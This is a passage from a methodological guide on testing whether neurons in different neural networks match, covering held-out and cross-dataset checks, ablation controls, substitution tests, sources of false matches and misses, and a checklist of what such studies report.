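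The split should keep each document or image whole, because neighbouring tokens are too alike to count as new evidence. Cross-validation uses the data more fully by dividing the documents into, say, five parts, choosing partners on four, scoring the pairs on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the test. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* reports all its alignment scores as averages over five such parts.

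The held-out score is slightly conservative because the chosen partner may not be the true best match. Checking on held-out data matters most for neurons that rarely fire and for small samples.

### A different kind of input

A match can hold on one kind of text and fail on another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT, a language model from Google. Many neurons had a clear pattern on each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to the next. For one neuron, the sentences suggested a different meaning on each of three datasets.

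Re-scoring the pairs on a second source of text, or separately on each kind of text within the first, reveals matches that hold on only some kinds of text. Suppose two neurons correlate at 0.9 on everything except code, where they are uncorrelated, and each neuron has the same mean and variance on code as on other text. If 12% of the tokens are code, the overall correlation is 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.79, so the failure on code is easy to miss. If half the tokens were code, the correlation would be 0.45.

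The opposite error comes from neurons that share only a broad preference. Suppose two neurons have an average activation of 1 on code and 0 elsewhere, and otherwise fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. If 12% of the data is code, their correlation is 0.73. Within code alone it is 0, so neither neuron could replace the other in distinguishing pieces of code.

### The whole range of activations

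Researchers often judge a neuron by the inputs that activate it most strongly, but two neurons can share those inputs and respond differently to the rest. Suppose two neurons both fire at strength 10 on the same 20 of 10,000 tokens. Each also fires at strength 5 on 400 other tokens, with no overlap between the two sets. Their top 20 examples are identical, but the correlation between their activations is 0.13.

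Grouping the tokens by A's activation and averaging B's within each group shows where the agreement lies.

| A's activation | Tokens | B's average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 400 | 0 |
| 0 | 9,580 | 0.21 |

The grouping should also run from B to A. It is useful for highly correlated pairs too, since a few strong firings can dominate the score.

Dravid and colleagues showed a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As the number of images rose from 2 to 50, the model classified fewer neurons as having a single feature, although the gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed stable. They also tested whether the model could predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But five of the ten images were the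 next most activating and the other five came from the bottom half, so the test didn't cover moderate activations.

### Output weights

In language models, comparing two neurons' direct effects on the token scores can show whether neurons that fire on the same inputs also change the predictions in the same way. A neuron's direct effects are its outgoing weights multiplied by the matrix that turns the final internal state into token scores, which gives one number per token.

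Gurnee and colleagues found prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a related set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower them. Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A prediction neuron and a suppression neuron for the same set could therefore fire on much the same text and match on activations. Comparing their weights would distinguish them.

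| | 1970 | 1984 | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Effect of B | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The cosine between the two lists is −0.99, no matter how well the activations agree. For real lists, the cosine has to be compared with a chance level, which can be estimated from random pairs of neurons in the same two layers.

This comparison works best near the output, where neurons act directly on the token scores, whereas early neurons act mostly through later layers. Even in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, the neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found to lower the model's confidence has almost no direct effect on the scores, because it acts through the normalisation step before the output. More generally, similarity in activations can differ from similarity in effects. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) grouped units by similarity and found stark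 differences between upstream similarity (in the information that reaches the units) and downstream similarity (in what they pass on).

### Switching neurons off

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value, usually zero, and measures how the model's predictions change. One measure is the increase in loss, the model's average prediction error. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

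$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

averaged over positions in the text, where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of token $x$ before and after the ablation. If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after, the divergence is 0.085 nats. The loss can fall when a change happens to favour the right token, whereas the divergence is positive whenever the predictions change.

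Nandan and colleagues ablated neurons in GPT-2 small at three points in training. Zeroing all the universal neurons, those with an excess correlation above 0.5, changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The pattern was the same with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, and whether they measured loss or divergence. When they ablated one layer at a time, the universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

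Taken literally, the result is surprising because universal neurons make up only about 6% of the network, so the second test would have switched off the other 94% with little harm. But Nandan and colleagues also call the other neurons "control" neurons and don't say how many they ablated in each test, so the control group may have been smaller. Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, think that their own focus on a subset of individual neurons ignores the vast majority of the network's computation.

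The first layer's dominance suggests a narrower explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons responding to a single word or word piece are mainly in the first two layers, where they seem to extend the model's representation of each token. Zeroing them would damage the input to every later layer, so the total effect may be little evidence about universal neurons in deeper layers.

### Fair controls

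Universal neurons have properties that make them likely to matter whether or not they have a match in another network. Gurnee and colleagues found that they usually have long weight vectors (large weight norms). A neuron multiplies its outgoing weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the model's running list of numbers. With an average activation of 0.5, a neuron whose outgoing weights have length 4 adds a vector of length 2, and one with length 1 adds a vector of length 0.5. Removing the first neuron will usually do more damage.

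The control group for a set of matched neurons should contain the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers, with similar norms and preferably similar firing rates. Suppose that zeroing 100 matched neurons gives a divergence of 0.40, zeroing 100 random neurons gives 0.05, and zeroing 100 controls from the same layers with similar norms gives 0.30. The matched neurons have eight times the effect of the random ones but only 1.3 times the effect of the controls. Drawing many control groups shows whether the remaining difference is larger than the variation between them.

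Published controls usually meet only some of these conditions. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compared removing chosen sparse-autoencoder features with removing the same number of random features from the same layer, but did not control for size. It also checked that the removal left well-formed sentences nearly unaffected, which is a useful test of whether an effect is specific. Gurnee and colleagues compared the confidence-changing neuron with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, but excluded the 10% with the largest norms. The tested neuron has the 15th largest norm in the whole model, so all the controls had smaller norms.

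Disabling random groups of units can lower accuracy more than one might expect. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used 500 sentence pairs to find the 1% of units most involved in each grammatical phenomenon, then tested those units on another 500 pairs. Replacing their activations with an average value lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%.

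The replacement value also matters, because zero suits a neuron that is usually silent but can be abnormal for one that is usually active. In the same study, the accuracy drops from zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of at least 0.988 in most models, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often well away from zero. The ablation evidence on matched neurons comes from zero ablation in GPT-2, so it needs repeating with mean ablation.

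A small effect from ablating a neuron doesn't rule out a match, because other parts of the network may take over its role. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on language models, in which later components with normally dormant backup behaviour became active after an ablation and hid its effect. Near-duplicate neurons can also hide the effect. Removing one of GPT-2 medium's 105 first-token neurons leaves 104 in place, so a fair test would remove the whole group.

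### Testing that two neurons do the same job

Even a well-controlled ablation shows only that a neuron matters in its own network. Two neurons may each change the predictions by 0.05 nats when removed, even though removing one makes years more likely and removing the other makes them less likely.

A closer test is to ablate neuron A in the first network and neuron B in the second, record how each token's probability changes on the same text, and correlate the two lists of changes. Unmatched neurons with similar norms again show what correlation to expect by chance.

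Substitution is a stricter test that replaces B's activations with A's and measures how much of the performance lost by zeroing B returns. A linear fit on separate text must first convert A's activations to B's scale and offset. If the second network's loss is 3.00 normally, 3.10 with B zeroed and 3.02 with A's activations substituted, the substitution reverses 80% of the increase. Activations from an unmatched neuron, converted in the same way, should reverse much less. Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Nandan and colleagues report such a test, so their evidence that matched neurons do the same job is only correlational.

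### One neuron that finds JavaScript

Dravid and colleagues tested how well a single matched neuron could find JavaScript functions in CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages, each labeled with its language. JavaScript accounts for 58,025 of the functions and about 6% of the tokens. The neuron came from Pythia-6.9B and had been matched with a neuron in OPT-6.7B on text from the Pile. The researchers ranked all the functions by the neuron's average activation and took the highest-ranked ones until they had about 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript portion.

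For comparison, they did the same with an unmatched neuron from the same layer that also responds to JavaScript. They chose both neurons before using CodeSearchNet. A language model labelled each neuron's strongest contexts in the Pile, and among the neurons with a JavaScript label, they chose the one with the highest average activation on its top 20 contexts.

They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions selected, and is 1 for a perfect selection. They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on new JavaScript code.

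| Training data | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by the unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript functions | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The unmatched neuron was barely better than chance at finding JavaScript, but the functions it selected gave a clearly better model than random functions did. In the examples shown, it selected PHP and other web code, which probably shares enough syntax with JavaScript to help.

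The result is strong evidence that this neuron is selective on data unlike the mixture used to find it. But the experiment covered only one matched neuron, one unmatched neuron and one language, so it can't show how often matched neurons are this selective or how often unmatched ones fail. Repeating it for all six languages, with several neurons for each, would show whether the gap is typical. The experiment also didn't use the OPT partner, so it doesn't test the match itself. Running the partner as a filter and comparing the two selections would test it.

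### False matches

Some pairs score high for reasons unrelated to the content of the text, such as token position. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the first three layers, that respond to how far a token is from the start of the text. If both networks read the same stretches of 512 tokens, the activations of these neurons correlate even when their responses differ in shape. For example, an activation proportional to position and one proportional to its square have a correlation of 0.97. A study may still count such a pair as a match because both neurons track position, but not as evidence of a shared concept.

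| Source of the false match | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Position in the text | The score drops after subtracting each neuron's average activation at every position |
| The first token | The score collapses when the first token of each stretch is left out |
| A few outlier inputs | The score changes sharply when one document or image is left out |
| A shared preference for one kind of text | The score is high on the mixture and low within each kind |
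| Two features that usually occur together, such as fur and dogs | The neurons disagree on inputs chosen to separate the features, such as photographs of cats |

### False misses

A neuron without an acceptable partner may still have a counterpart in another form. For example, if the other network splits the neuron's feature over three neurons, the correlation with each is about 0.58. A sparse mapping can recover this kind of match.

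Matching is harder when neurons mix features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* gives an example in which one network's neurons combine features (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while the other's combine (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. If the features are independent and equally strong, each neuron correlates at 0.5 with two neurons in the other network.

If the partners are uncorrelated with one another, the sum of their squared correlations with the neuron equals the share of its variance that they explain together, which distinguishes the two cases. For the split feature, the sum is 3 × 0.58² ≈ 1, so the three partners together explain nearly all of the neuron's variance. For the shifted groups, it is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and no weighted sum of the other network's neurons does better, so a sparse mapping can't recover the other half. Separating the features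 in both networks first, for example with sparse autoencoders, may recover it.

Other misses come from the procedure.

| Source of the false miss | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The inputs rarely contain the neuron's feature | The neuron has few firings, and its score rises on more suitable inputs |
| The partner lies outside the layers searched | The score rises when the search covers all layers |
| Near-duplicates compete for one partner | The best score is high, but a mutual or one-to-one rule rejects the pair |
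| The rotation baseline is high | The raw correlation is close to 1, but the excess is below the threshold |

### What a study should report

1. The networks: their architectures, seeds and training checkpoints, and the matching fraction with each network in turn as the reference.
2. The inputs: their source, the number of independent documents or images as well as tokens, the positions left out, and the alignment method if the networks divide their input differently.
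3. The neurons: whether the activations come from before or after the activation function, how many neurons are dead, and the minimum number of firings.
4. The score and the search: the formula, the treatment of negative values, and the layers that supplied candidates.
5. The pairing rule, including whether neurons may share a partner.
6. The baseline: what it preserves, how many times the study drew it, and how high it is in each layer.
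7. The matching fraction for each layer and for the whole network, with its numerator and denominator, over a range of thresholds and for raw as well as excess correlations.
8. The uncertainty, from resampling documents and from leaving out one network at a time.
9. The share of pairs that still pass on held-out inputs and on a second kind of input.
10. For every ablation, the number, layers and norms of the ablated neurons and of the controls, the replacement value, and the effects of both groups as numbers.
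11. How the study chose the neurons it presents as examples, and how many candidates it chose them from.
12. A file listing each pair by layer and index, with its scores, so that others can run checks the study left out.
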